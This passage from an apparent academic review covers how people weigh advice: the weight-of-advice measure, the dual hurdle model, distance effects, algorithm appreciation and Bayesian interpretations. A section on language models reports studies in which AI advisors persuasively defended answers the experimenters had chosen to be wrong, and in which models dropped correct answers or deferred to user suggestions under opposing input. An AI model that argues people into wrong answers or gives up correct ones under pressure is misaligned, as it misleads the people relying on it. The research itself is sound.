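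*The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* (Schultze and Chen, 2025) lists the three peaks among the core phenomena of advice taking, and looks for these phenomena in a task that needs no general knowledge. In the first study, 83 German students estimated the annual rainfall of 72 Asian cities, with between zero and five imperfect measurements for each city. They then saw a simulated colleague's estimate and how many measurements the colleague had, which also ranged from zero to five. The mean weight on the colleague's estimate was 0.45, or 0.44 when both had the same number of measurements. When students had no measurements and the colleague had some, they gave the colleague's estimate a weight of 0.89, so they still put some weight on their own blind guess.

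The core phenomena appeared in this task too, but its design makes peaks in the distribution of weights hard to interpret, because even a perfect judge would have produced three peaks when all trials are pooled. In 5 of the 36 combinations of measurements, only the colleague had any, so the best weight on the colleague's estimate was 1. In another 5, only the student had measurements, so the best weight was 0. In 6 more, both had the same number, so the best weight was 0.5.

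### The dual hurdle model

Himmelstein's dual hurdle model, published in 2022, treats declining advice and fully adopting it as distinct decisions instead of as extreme averages. The name refers to the two exact weights, 0 and 1, which the model separates from all the weights in between. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the model in two stages.

In the first stage, the judge declines, adopts or compromises. The model gives declining and adopting a score each, while compromising always has a score of 0. A score adds up the effects of whatever the researcher thinks matters, such as the advice distance or the advisor's competence. The scores turn into probabilities like this:

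probability of declining = e^(decline score) / (1 + e^(decline score) + e^(adopt score))

probability of adopting = e^(adopt score) / (1 + e^(decline score) + e^(adopt score))

probability of compromising = 1 − probability of declining − probability of adopting

If the decline score is 0 and the adopt score is −1.5, the judge declines with probability 0.45, adopts with probability 0.10 and compromises with probability 0.45.

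The second stage applies only to a judge who compromises. The model draws the weight from a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1. Its shape depends on its mean and its concentration, which sets how tightly the weights cluster around the mean. With a mean of 0.5, all weights are equally likely at a concentration of 2, and about two thirds lie between 0.35 and 0.65 at a concentration of 10. Distance, competence and other predictors can change both the mean and the concentration, separately from their effects in the first stage.

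The mean weight over all trials is then:

mean weight = probability of adopting + probability of compromising × mean weight when compromising

For the judge above, the mean weight on advice is 0.10 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.325. This looks like ordinary egocentric discounting, but when the judge compromises, they move halfway to the advice on average. The mean is below 0.5 only because they decline advice far more often than they adopt it.

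This judge's mean weight could rise to 0.40 in two ways. The judge could decline the advice on 30 per cent of trials instead of 45 and compromise on the extra 15 per cent, or decline as often as before but move two thirds of the way towards the advice when compromising. A researcher who knows only the mean can't tell which has happened.

On the Norwegian game show, for example, contestants declined 12 per cent of the advice and adopted 22 per cent. They compromised on the other 66 per cent, moving only slightly past the midpoint, with a mean weight between 0.53 and 0.57 depending on who had advised them. Putting these figures into the formula gives 0.22 + 0.66 × 0.55 = 0.58, the mean for the show. This is higher than the mean for laboratory judges largely because contestants rarely declined advice.

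Differences between countries can also arise at either stage. Mercier and colleagues (2012) found that Japanese students took more advice than French students because they more often adopted it completely. When Schultze and Chen gave the rainfall task to German and Chinese participants, the Chinese participants took more advice because they averaged more often. Schultze and Chen suspect that the questions in the older study led students to adopt advice completely. Students had to say, for example, when Marilyn Monroe died and when the Empire State Building was finished, and the Japanese students' initial estimates were much less accurate than the French students'. Someone who has no idea of the answer has good reason to adopt the advice completely.

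Himmelstein and Budescu fitted the model to data from three earlier papers and found that individuals differed substantially in how often they chose and how often they averaged. They describe the first stage as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort judgement, but this is an interpretation, because the model is fitted to the final answers and does not measure effort. A judge can think for a long time and then keep the initial estimate. The model also classifies answers by their value, so a judge who would like to move from 150 coins to 152 but stays at 150 out of a preference for round numbers counts as having declined the advice.

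In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis presented in 2026, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues fitted the dual hurdle model to more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge–advisor studies. Compromising was the most common strategy overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. But strategies varied widely between studies and between participants, and in some studies people declined advice more often than they compromised.

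This corrects the impression that people mostly choose one estimate over the other, but it doesn't show that they average consistently. A judge who compromises on 60 per cent of trials and declines the advice on the rest still loses accuracy by switching, as the variance of 70 in the earlier example shows. Compromising also covers every weight between 0 and 1, including a step of only 5 per cent towards the advice. Since people rarely adopt advice fully, much of the low mean weight must come from frequent declining in some studies, and most of it from small steps in others.

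### An experiment in which people seemed to average

Love and colleagues drew a different conclusion from the experiment in which a bot advised 89 people about the colours in a moving display. Participants gave a second answer on 105 trials and saw a recommendation on four-fifths of them, so each person received about 84 pieces of advice. That is enough to study each person separately, whereas Yaniv's students, for example, judged only 15 dates.

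The true share of each colour was between 40 and 60 per cent. At first the bot's recommendation was always within 1.5 percentage points of the truth. In a middle phase it could be wrong by up to 10 points, and then it became accurate again. The table shows the average errors in percentage points and the mean weight participants gave the bot. The last column is the weight that precision would justify if participants' errors were roughly normal, unbiased and independent of the bot's.

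| Phase | Participants' initial error | Bot's error | Mean weight | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate bot | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Inaccurate bot | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Accurate bot again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.94 |

Participants gave the inaccurate bot about the weight it deserved, but gave the accurate one little more than half. Truncation explains part of the shortfall, since it lowers a mean that ought to be near 1. When the bot's accuracy recovered, people trusted it less than they had at the start. Their own initial estimates had improved a little, which justified relying on the bot slightly less. But their revised estimates were off by an average of 1.79 points in the last phase, compared with 1.58 in the first, so the loss of trust made them less accurate.

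Love and colleagues then used a Bayesian comparison that penalised complexity to test three models of how far each person moved their estimate. In the linear model, the shift is proportional to the advice distance, so the weight is the same at every distance. In the self-doubt model, the shift is proportional to the square of the distance, so people give distant advice more weight. In the agent-doubt model, it is proportional to the square root of the distance, so they give distant advice less weight.

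Of the three models, the linear model fitted best for 63 of the 89 people in the first phase and 50 in the last. It fitted best for 77 people in at least one of those phases and for 36 in both. The self-doubt model fitted best for 16 people in the first phase and 22 in the last, but for only 4 in both. The agent-doubt model fitted best for 10 people in the first phase and 17 in the last, and for nobody in both. Love and colleagues left the middle phase out of these counts because it had fewer trials and people's trust was changing quickly.

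Love and colleagues suggest that earlier studies of advice distance may have disagreed because each mixed people with different strategies. Their own data give this little support. Of the 63 people whose answers were linear in the first phase, 57 per cent were linear again in the last, compared with 54 per cent of the 26 whose first-phase answers were not linear. A person's best model in the first phase therefore barely predicted their best model in the last. Either people change strategy or the method often picks the wrong model for a given person, and they allow for both.

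The comparison also doesn't test whether people average, because none of the three models describes a person who rejects the advice on some trials and adopts it on others. If someone adopts it 30 per cent of the time whatever the distance, their shifts scatter around a straight line with a slope of 0.3, and the linear model would usually fit them better than either curve. The result for 77 out of 89 participants is evidence that most people's weights don't depend on distance in this task. The evidence for averaging comes mainly from plots of individual participants, in which Love and colleagues saw little sign of mixed strategies, and from the distribution of weights.

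That distribution had peaks at 0 and 1 only after truncation, which moved the 26 per cent of weights outside this range to the nearest limit. Love and colleagues ask whether truncation could also explain Soll and Larrick's peaks, but conclude that those peaks came largely from real answers, because few of Soll and Larrick's weights were out of range.

A slider can also hide real peaks. People who mean to keep their initial estimate will rarely put the slider back on exactly the same spot, so some of their weights fall just below 0 and about as many just above it. If every weight outside the range came from someone trying to keep their own estimate or adopt the advice, a similar number would lie just inside it, and about half of all answers would be attempts to choose one estimate over the other. The real share is probably lower, because when the advice is close to the initial estimate, a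 slip can push even a compromise out of range. Even so, the smooth distribution is only weak evidence against choosing.

### Can both findings be right?

Love and colleagues offer two explanations for why their participants seemed to average while Soll and Larrick's often chose one estimate or the other. One is that all their trials asked for the same kind of judgement, about coloured dots, so nobody would already know some of the answers. Most experiments ask unrelated questions, and a judge who knows one date from school but has no idea of another can sensibly decline the advice on the first and adopt it on the second.

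Asking the same kind of question every time is not enough to stop people from choosing between their own estimate and the advice instead of averaging them. In experiments that Schultze and colleagues published in 2015, judges estimated 60 flight distances, 60 calorie contents or 60 dates in a row, and declined a large share of the advice. How much the judge's knowledge varies between questions may matter more. It varies even among flight distances, since a student from Berlin may know the distance to Paris but not to Nicosia.

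The other explanation is feedback. Love and colleagues' participants saw the true proportion after every trial and could learn that their way of combining the numbers worked. Soll and Larrick's participants got no such feedback, so they may have had no reason to prefer one strategy over another and switched more or less at random. If that is right, switching should reduce accuracy less in jobs where people quickly find out whether they were right.

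The slider may contribute, but it can't explain everything. Contestants on the game show also used a slider, and only 10 of their 144 weights were outside the range from 0 to 1. About 50 were at 0 or 1 after truncation, so at least 40 were real decisions to decline or adopt the advice. An experiment with the coloured display could separate these explanations by having some people type their answers and others use the slider, with and without feedback.

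How much the strategy matters also depends on the questions. On the game show, the contestant and the advisor were both too high 71 times, both too low 46 times, and on opposite sides of the truth only 30 times. With so little bracketing, the average error would have been 22 per cent of the scale if contestants had declined all advice or adopted all of it, and 21 per cent if they had always taken the midpoint.

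### Advice that is very near or very far

If the errors of both people are normally distributed and the judge knows how accurate each of them is, the best weight is the same at every advice distance. Psychologists have had other expectations, mostly based on social judgement theory, which Sherif and Hovland developed around 1960 to explain changes of attitude. In this theory, a message that differs moderately from someone's opinion changes it most, and a very different message changes it less. Applied to advice, the simplest version is:

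shift = a × distance − b × distance²

weight of advice = shift / distance = a − b × distance

If the weight people give to advice falls steadily as the advice gets further from their own estimate, the shift in their estimate first grows and then shrinks. Schultze and colleagues compared this with a simpler idea, that advice acts like any other stimulus and more distant advice moves people further, though perhaps by ever smaller increments.

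They also allowed for a zone around the initial estimate where the judge regards the advice as practically the same answer and sees no reason to move. This lowers the weight given to very near advice under both theories.

They tested this in six experiments. In most of them, a computer generated the advice from each judge's own estimate, placing it from 5 per cent up to 75 or 150 per cent away. The fifth experiment used dates from German history since 1800 and copied much of Yaniv's method, with a different numbered advisor for each question. Percentages make no sense for dates, so the computer scaled the distances to how far a test group's answers had been from the true date.

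The results were similar in all six. Weights rose steeply as the advice moved away from the initial estimate, then levelled off or fell slowly. Schultze and colleagues fitted one curve to the combined data, using the distance and its logarithm, and it peaks at a distance of 64 per cent. The table shows the weights the curve implies and the resulting average shift for a judge who first estimated 100 coins. These figures leave out the curve's intercept, which did not differ significantly from zero.

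| Advice, in coins | Distance | Weight on the advice | Average shift, in coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 5% | 0.15 | 1 |
| 120 | 20% | 0.27 | 5 |
| 164 | 64% | 0.32 | 20 |
| 250 | 150% | 0.27 | 40 |

Schultze and colleagues split the data at the distance where advice received the most weight. Up to that point, weight increased with distance in all six experiments. Beyond it, weight tended to fall in all six, but the fall was significant in only three and not in the combined data. People clearly discount very near advice, but the evidence that they discount very far advice, at least at distances up to 150 per cent, is much weaker.

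The last column of the table doesn't fit social judgement theory. The judge advised 250 moves a smaller share of the distance towards the advice than the one advised 164, but shifts twice as far. The shift didn't become smaller in any of the experiments as the advice got further away. Schultze and colleagues acknowledge that even more extreme advice might still reduce it. For example, someone who said that the jar of 100 coins held 10,000 would presumably not change anyone's estimate.

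People give little weight to advice close to their own estimate, mainly because they often decline it. In the experiment with historical dates, judges kept their initial estimate about 80 per cent of the time when the advice was closest, as they had with flight distances. This share dropped quickly as the advice got further from their estimate, then settled at around 40 per cent. In the third experiment, half of the judges heard that their advisor had ranked 7th out of 100 people, and the other half heard 78th. Judges declined distant advice about 20 per cent of the time when it came from the better advisor and almost twice as often when it came from the worse one.

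When Himmelstein and Budescu fitted the dual hurdle model to Schultze and colleagues' data, they also traced the low weight on advice close to people's own estimates to the first stage, in which people decide whether to decline the advice. They traced egocentric discounting in general to the second stage, in which people who compromised moved too little.

Rounding may explain some of the cases where judges declined advice close to their own estimate. Many judges answer in multiples of ten, and the researchers also rounded the advice on flight distances to the nearest ten kilometres. A judge who estimates 200 km and is advised 210 km has no round number in between. In the last two experiments, the advice was always at least two units from the judge's estimate so that a midpoint existed, but a judge who thinks in round numbers would not use it.

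### Why other studies found a fall, a rise or no effect

Some researchers have found that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate. The better-informed students in Yaniv's second study did this, and when Yaniv and Milyavsky showed judges several opinions at once, the judges greatly discounted the ones far from their own. Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011) found that judges were less likely to give advice more than half the weight when it was further from their own estimate.

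Other studies have reported that people give more weight to advice that is further from their own estimate. Mesbah and colleagues (2021) found this, as did Hütter and Ache (2016) in *Seeking advice*, where judges could look at as many advisors' estimates as they liked before answering again. People also tend to combine two estimates of their own more often when these are further apart, according to Herzog and Hertwig. Logg and colleagues (2019) found no effect of distance.

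Schultze and colleagues argue that earlier researchers missed the rise in the weight given to advice at short distances because they sorted distances into a few broad categories, or recorded only whether the weight was above half. Their fourth experiment tested whether the categories themselves change how people react. Some judges received advice at only four distances and others at many, and both groups reacted the same way.

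The curve can also explain some of the disagreement. A researcher who gives advice 5 to 60 per cent away from people's own estimates would find that its weight rises with distance, while one who uses distances of 65 to 150 per cent would find a slight fall. One who compares 30 per cent with 130 would find almost no difference, because the curve gives weights of 0.30 and 0.29. Love and colleagues' scale ran only from 35 to 65 per cent, so the bot's advice could hardly look absurd, which may be why a straight line fitted well. None of their three models allowed the weight to rise and then fall.

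But Yaniv's better-informed students gave far advice about half the weight of near advice, a much bigger drop than the curve implies. Judges' beliefs about themselves and the advisor must matter too. In the earlier example of a consistent judge and an advisor who is erratic on half of the jars, the best weight on the advice falls from 0.42 when it is 6 coins away to 0.01 when it is 60 coins away. If the two people swap roles, the best weight rises from 0.58 to 0.99 over the same distances. A large disagreement suggests that the more erratic person has made a big mistake, so distant advice deserves less weight if that person is the advisor and more if it is the judge. Some formal models of trust only allow the weight to fall with distance.

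The first inaccurate recommendation in Love and colleagues' experiment comes close to testing this. Until then the bot had always been nearly right, so participants had good reason to blame themselves for a large disagreement. On average they gave this recommendation a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 for the one before it, and the statistical evidence for a drop was marginal. After seeing how wrong the bot could be, they gave its advice a weight of 0.32 over the whole phase.

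In Hütter and Ache's experiments, distant advice also led judges to look at more estimates, and judges gave more weight to advice based on more estimates. This is sensible because the average of several estimates deserves more weight than a single one. Most experiments, by contrast, give judges only one piece of advice and no way to check it.

It is harder to establish whether people lose accuracy by treating near and far advice differently. Schultze and colleagues generated the advice from the judges' own estimates, so it carried no information about the truth and there was no right weight to compare with. If the right weight were 0.5, a judge at 100 coins who ignored advice of 105 would add only about 6 (0.25 × 5²) to the expected squared error, whereas ignoring advice of 164 would add 1,024 (0.25 × 64²). Ignoring near advice therefore does little harm for most purposes, though Schultze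 and colleagues mention the dosage of medicines as an exception, because even a small correction can change the outcome.

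## Advice from algorithms and language models

Several of the judges described so far took advice from a computer, but experimenters rarely compared that advice with advice from an equally accurate person. In the cleanest comparison, judges see the same figure labelled as coming from either a computer or a person, so that only the supposed source differs.

### One number with two labels

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph and then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds. Some read that this was the average estimate of participants in an earlier experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the figure was the average of 415 guesses and averaging is a simple algorithm. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when they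 thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. With about a hundred people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.25.

The term "algorithm appreciation" is a reply to "algorithm aversion", which comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In their experiments, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even though it forecast better than the humans they chose instead. The findings are compatible. Logg and colleagues point out that people in the earlier study who had not seen the algorithm err chose it more often than they chose a human. The people guessing weights had not seen their algorithm err either.

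The two sources are equally accurate because they give the same figure, but judges don't know that and, with only a label to go on, may reasonably expect software to make fewer mistakes than people. Both groups gave the advice far too little weight. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so anyone who adopted the advice would have been one pound off. "Appreciation" therefore means that people gave advice more weight when it was attributed to an algorithm, though still too little.

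The effect also appeared when people forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted how attractive one person would find another. Researchers who tried to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite. The effect weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, took less algorithmic advice than the public did and were less accurate as a result.

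In a business forecasting experiment by Önkal and colleagues (2009), people gave more weight to human input than to a statistical forecast. They gave the statistical forecast a weight of only 0.28, although the researchers had told them it was good.

### Adopting the figure outright

Himmelstein and Budescu fitted the dual hurdle model to the data of Logg and colleagues. The model separates the choice to decline, adopt or compromise from the size of a compromise. People gave more weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm because they were more likely to adopt it outright, not because they made larger compromises. If 15 more people in every 100 adopted the advice instead of declining it, the mean weight on the advice would rise by 0.15, which is the whole gap between the labels in the weight-guessing experiment.

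So a higher average weight on algorithmic advice doesn't always mean people are using it better. Adopting the advice whole worked well for the photograph because the algorithm's figure was almost exactly right. If the algorithm were only as accurate as the judge, adopting its figure would be no better than ignoring it, since neither choice cancels any error.

The reanalysis also revises the finding about professionals. They took less algorithmic advice than the public, but were also more likely to adopt a figure when it came from an algorithm. In separate forecasting data, the model detected algorithm appreciation for long-range forecasts that an earlier analysis had missed. At the 2026 symposium where Helmer and colleagues presented their meta-analysis, another talk reported algorithm appreciation for purely algorithmic advice and for advice combining human and algorithmic estimates.

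### Doctors and a cancer-risk calculator

*Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou, 2022) reports an experiment that tested whether doctors ignore an algorithm that contradicts them, and whether they follow it more if they know how it works. Each of the 157 general practitioners read 20 descriptions of fictional patients and estimated how many out of 100 such patients would have colorectal cancer. They then saw the estimate from QCancer, a calculator available to British doctors, and answered again. Doctors who wanted to keep their first answer had to retype it, so declining the advice saved no effort. The doctors gave the algorithm a mean weight of 0.54.

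The mean obscures a familiar split between doctors keeping their own estimate (29 per cent of cases) and adopting the calculator's (27 per cent). Their final estimate was near the midpoint, with a weight between 0.4 and 0.6, in only 12 per cent of cases.

These doctors' first estimates were 16.5 percentage points from the calculator's on average, and they moved 10.2 points towards it. By contrast, experienced doctors in an earlier study had said that they ignored an algorithm when it conflicted with their judgement. The doctors moved further when the disagreement was larger, but each extra point of disagreement added less movement, falling from 0.78 points when the two estimates were close to about 0.58 points when they were 50 points apart. Schultze and colleagues found the same pattern with flight distances and historical dates.

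Half of the doctors read that the calculator's makers had used the records of 2.5 million patients and that it could tell patients with cancer from those without about 90 per cent of the time. This made no clear difference, as the informed doctors moved only 0.4 points further than the others (95 per cent interval: 1.2 points less to 1.9 points more). Perhaps the other half assumed that researchers would show them only a sound tool. Zonca and colleagues' participants also kept underusing good artificial advisers after reading a description of the advisers' abilities.

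A weight of 0.54 is among the highest in the literature, but it was probably too low. The descriptions contained only facts relevant to QCancer's calculation, so the doctors had almost no information that the calculator lacked, and the calculator was based on statistics from millions of patients. The experiment can't show that doctors prefer machines to people, because no human advisor took part.

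### Current AI systems as advisors

The 2026 forecasting experiment by Liu and Sinchaisri compared AI advice with human advice. Judged by the mean weight, people relied slightly more on the human expert than on the city's AI system or a personal AI assistant. Judged by the slopes, they relied most on the city's system. Neither ranking is much evidence of how people treat machine advice as such, because every participant saw the three sources in the same order and with different forecasting tasks, and no working AI system produced the advice.

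The weight of advice measures how much people use advice they have seen, but not whether they obtain it in the first place. Another part of the experiment had ten rounds in which participants could see the personal assistant's figure only if they typed a code within eight or ten seconds. They obtained it in 51 per cent of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25 per cent when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never obtained it, so it could not influence them.

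Other experiments from 2026 used real AI systems, but the AI gave a verdict or an argument instead of a number, so the weight of advice can't be calculated. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026), 377 Americans looked at photographs of faces and stated the probability that each person was over 21. An AI then announced "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", and participants could change their figure. Across 60,252 pairs of answers, they moved an average of 7 percentage points towards the recommendation.

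Participants changed their beliefs most when the AI's recommendation went against a firm belief, which is the reverse of what Bayes' rule implies. If an AI is right 80 per cent of the time and its answer is "over 21", a person who thought the probability was 50 per cent should go up to 80, a rise of 30 points. Someone who thought it was 5 per cent should go up to only 17, a rise of 12 points. Kovach and colleagues got a better fit from models in which people move part of the way towards some belief that agrees with the recommendation. This is much like giving advice a weight, except that the AI gives no probability, so each person has to supply one. When the answer was "over 21", people who already put the probability at about 62 per cent or more hardly moved. The same patterns appeared whether or not participants had read how accurate the AI was.

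In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered two-option questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each. The experimenters chose which answer the advisor would defend. In the comparison between language-model and human advisors, participants relied on the language model 83 per cent of the time and on another person 65 per cent.

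This result differs in kind from the one with two labels, because the experimenters made the advisors equally accurate but their arguments still differed. In another of the experiments, the model was much less persuasive when participants saw only its answer, so a good part of its advantage probably came from what it wrote rather than from being a machine.

Feedback mattered more than the advisor's record. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a model that had always been right in 67 per cent of cases and one that had always been wrong in 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 per cent respectively. In a pretest, students answered only 47 per cent of the questions correctly, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to help them spot a bad advisor.

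People can also rate AI advice highly without acting on it. In Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, participants decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed it with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The experimenters told participants truthfully which kind of advisor they had, although only 64 per cent of those who talked to a person believed it. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, by about 0.9 standard deviations, and the gap remained when the analysis left out those who doubted that their advisor was human. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

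People may still have given the advice some weight. Only 64 per cent of the AI advisors and a third of the human ones suggested a sum, which averaged about £36 for both kinds. If people started at around £30 and moved the usual 30 per cent of the way towards the suggestion, the AI advisors would have raised the average donation by a little over £1. The experiment could not have detected a shift that small, because each average was uncertain by about £4 either way. The advisors also added little new, as 87 per cent of the AI ones and 47 per cent of the human ones affirmed what the person already wanted to do.

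The high ratings may not hold for every kind of advice. In the *Me vs. the machine?* experiments, people rated ChatGPT's advice more highly than human advice only when they did not know that ChatGPT had written it.

### Language models as judges

Researchers have also put language models in the judge's place. In Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, a model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, then saw a fictitious second model's answer and its accuracy, between 50 and 100 per cent. The researchers mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two answers, and compared the change in confidence with what Bayes' rule prescribes.

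Supporting advice changed the model's confidence by about 1.1 times the Bayesian amount, and opposing advice by 2.58 times. If a model is 80 per cent confident and an advisor who is 70 per cent accurate disagrees, its confidence should fall 17 points to 63 per cent. A drop 2.58 times as large would leave it at 37 per cent, and it would switch to the other answer. Even when the advisor was no better than chance, the model usually switched if its initial confidence was below 77 per cent.

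The 2.58 measures a change of confidence in a choice between two answers, so it is not a weight of advice, which measures how far a numerical estimate moves. A ratio of 1 means confidence changed by the ideal amount, while a weight of 1 means the person adopted the advice completely.

In those trials the model could not see its first answer, and it switched after opposing advice 85 per cent of the time. It switched 39 per cent of the time when it could see that answer. Human judges normally see their initial estimate when they revise it.

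Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, also found that models give their own earlier answers too little weight. People who discount advice make roughly the opposite mistake. When a tool or a user suggested an answer to an arithmetic problem, the models gave the logarithm of their own initial odds a weight between 0.20 and 0.65, where Bayes' rule requires 1. If a model initially favours the right answer over the suggested one by 9 to 1, a weight of 0.4 shrinks those odds to 2.4 to 1 before the suggestion has any effect. Because these weights apply to the logarithm of the odds, they aren't weights of advice either.

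The way a source is labelled influences language models too, though not consistently. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes/no questions along with a group's unanimous answer. When nine "experts" gave a wrong answer to a reading-comprehension question, the models repeated it 37 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent when the same answer came from nine "other LLMs". In Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, eight models from 2024 also rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms. But when the prompt listed ten past predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm and asked for a bet on the better forecaster, the models picked the algorithm more often. When the task was predicting students' performance, they picked it 70 per cent of the time, although the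 human was the better forecaster in half of the trials.

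## Reading the weight as perceived precision

A judge who gives advice a weight of 0.3 probably thinks their own estimate is more accurate than the advisor's. If the judge combines estimates according to Bayes' rule, researchers can calculate how much more accurate the judge thinks it is. The calculation depends on assumptions about how people's errors are distributed, what the judge and advisor both know, and why the judge changed their estimate.

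### From beliefs to a weight

Suppose the judge's belief about the true value t follows a normal curve centred on the initial estimate, xJ, with precision τJ. The judge also thinks that the advisor's estimate, xA, equals the truth plus an independent, normally distributed error with precision τA. Bayes' rule multiplies two things for every possible value of t: how plausible the judge found it beforehand, and how likely the advisor would be to say xA if it were true. The product is proportional to

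e^(−½ [τJ (t − xJ)² + τA (t − xA)²])

This is another normal curve, and it peaks where the expression in square brackets is smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives τJ (t − xJ) + τA (t − xA) = 0, and solving for t gives the revised estimate:

revised estimate = (τJ × xJ + τA × xA) / (τJ + τA)

So the weight of advice is τA / (τJ + τA), where τJ and τA are the precisions the judge attributes to their own estimate and to the advice. This is the error-minimising weight for independent errors, except that it uses perceived precisions instead of true ones.

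The derivation also predicts how sure the judge should be after combining the two estimates, because the precision of the new belief is τJ + τA. A judge who thinks their own typical error is 10 coins and the advisor's is 20 should then expect a typical error of 8.9 coins.

### From a weight back to beliefs

Rearranging the formula gives the advisor's perceived precision relative to the judge's own:

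τA / τJ = weight / (1 − weight)

The square root of the inverse of the advisor's perceived precision relative to the judge's is the advisor's perceived typical error relative to the judge's. The table gives both ratios for weights from the experiments.

| Mean weight | Where it comes from | Advisor's perceived precision, relative to the judge's | Advisor's perceived typical error, relative to the judge's |
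|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Yaniv's better-informed students | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.30 | The traditional average | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 0.39 | Bailey and colleagues' pooled mean | 0.64 | 1.25 |
| 0.48 | Bailey and colleagues' high-quality advisors | 0.92 | 1.04 |
| 0.54 | Doctors using a cancer-risk calculator | 1.17 | 0.92 |

Taken literally, the fourth row implies judges believed that experts, and averages of several people's guesses, were slightly less accurate than their own single guess. Some people may think so, but it is hard to believe that most do.

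Averaging is one reason that weights can misrepresent perceived precision. A weight of w implies that the judge considers the advice w/(1 − w) times as precise as their own estimate. This ratio rises faster and faster as the weight approaches 1, so the ratio for an average weight differs from the average ratio. A judge who uses weights of 0.1 and 0.5 on two questions has a mean weight of 0.3, which implies a ratio of 0.43, but the ratios for the two questions are 0.11 and 1, which average 0.56. Declining advice implies a ratio of 0, as if the advisor knew nothing, and adopting it implies an infinite ratio. Many judges decline or adopt advice, but few of them can hold such extreme views about a fellow student.

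Changes in confidence are another reason to doubt that the weight reflects perceived precision. The students who estimated flight distances for Schultze and colleagues mostly ignored advice close to their own figure, but it made them more confident, which it couldn't have done if they had thought it had zero precision.

### When the weight stays the same at every distance

Under the formula, the weight on advice does not depend on how far the advice is from the judge's own estimate. This is true when errors are normal, but it can also be true when they are not. Suppose the judge is estimating the share of households that own a pet, and the judge's belief is worth a sample of 10 households, 4 of them with pets. The advisor has visited 30 other households and found pets in 18. Pooling the two samples gives 22 out of 40, or 55 per cent, which is three quarters of the way from the judge's 40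 per cent to the advisor's 60. The weight on the advice is 30/40 whatever the advisor found, because it depends only on the number of households in each sample, which serves as the measure of precision.

The weight varies with distance when the judge is unsure how precise the advisor is, as in the earlier example of an advisor who is erratic on half of the jars. It also varies when big errors are more common than under a normal curve. Vaeth (2026), in *Imprecision Attenuates Updating*, describes the statistician Philip Dawid's 1973 result that people should reject extreme advice and return to their original belief if the advisor's errors have heavy enough tails.

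A sensible judge can even move away from the advice. Suppose a shop sells jars of exactly 100 or exactly 200 coins, and the judge is 90 per cent sure that a jar holds 100. The judge's average estimate is 110. An advisor whose errors are normally distributed, and typically 20 coins, says 120. That figure is quite likely for a jar of 100 and almost impossible for a jar of 200, so the judge becomes practically certain that the jar holds 100. The estimate has fallen by 10 after advice that was 10 higher, so the measured weight is −1. Chambers and Healy proved in 2012 that people can be sure of ending up between their own estimate and the advice only if their beliefs and the advisor's errors are both symmetrical with a single peak.

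### Ranking advisors without normal errors

Vaeth asks how far the results for normally distributed errors hold when errors follow other curves. This requires a definition of "less precise" that works for curves of different shapes. Vaeth calls one source less precise than another if its errors become more common relative to the other's as they get larger. Formally, the ratio of its error density to the other's never falls as the error moves away from zero. Stretching a normal curve sideways makes a source less precise in this sense.

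Vaeth then proves that a less precise signal leaves the revised estimate closer to the initial one, whatever figure the signal shows. The proof requires symmetrical errors with a single peak, and an initial belief that is symmetrical and log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its curve bends downwards everywhere. Normal and logistic curves qualify. Conversely, if one source is not less precise than another in this sense, there is some initial belief and some signal for which it moves people further. Similarly, the surer people are to begin with, the less a given signal moves them, as long as the signal's errors are log-concave.

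These theorems justify using the weight on advice to rank perceived precision, but not to measure it. If a judge with a fixed initial belief moves further after hearing an estimate of 163 from one advisor than after hearing the same estimate from another, we can infer that the judge thinks the first is more precise, provided the two precisions can be ranked at all. Inferring the exact ratio requires knowing the shape of the errors. Suppose the judge's errors are normal and the advisor's follow a double-exponential curve, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, and both have a typical error of 10 coins. When the advice is 100 coins away from the judge's estimate, Bayes' rule moves the judge only 14 coins, a weight of 0.14. The formula would then give a perceived precision ratio of 0.16, although the judge knows that the two are equally accurate.

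Vaeth notes that overrating a signal can also make a crowd's average more accurate. Suppose everyone starts with the same belief, the truth is 20 units higher, and each person receives their own unbiased signal. People who give their signal a weight of 0.5 end up 10 units higher on average, and people who give it 0.8 end up 16 units higher. The second group's average is closer to the truth, even if 0.5 is the best weight for each individual, because the errors in individual signals largely cancel in an average while the pull of the shared starting belief does not.

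### When judge and advisor share information

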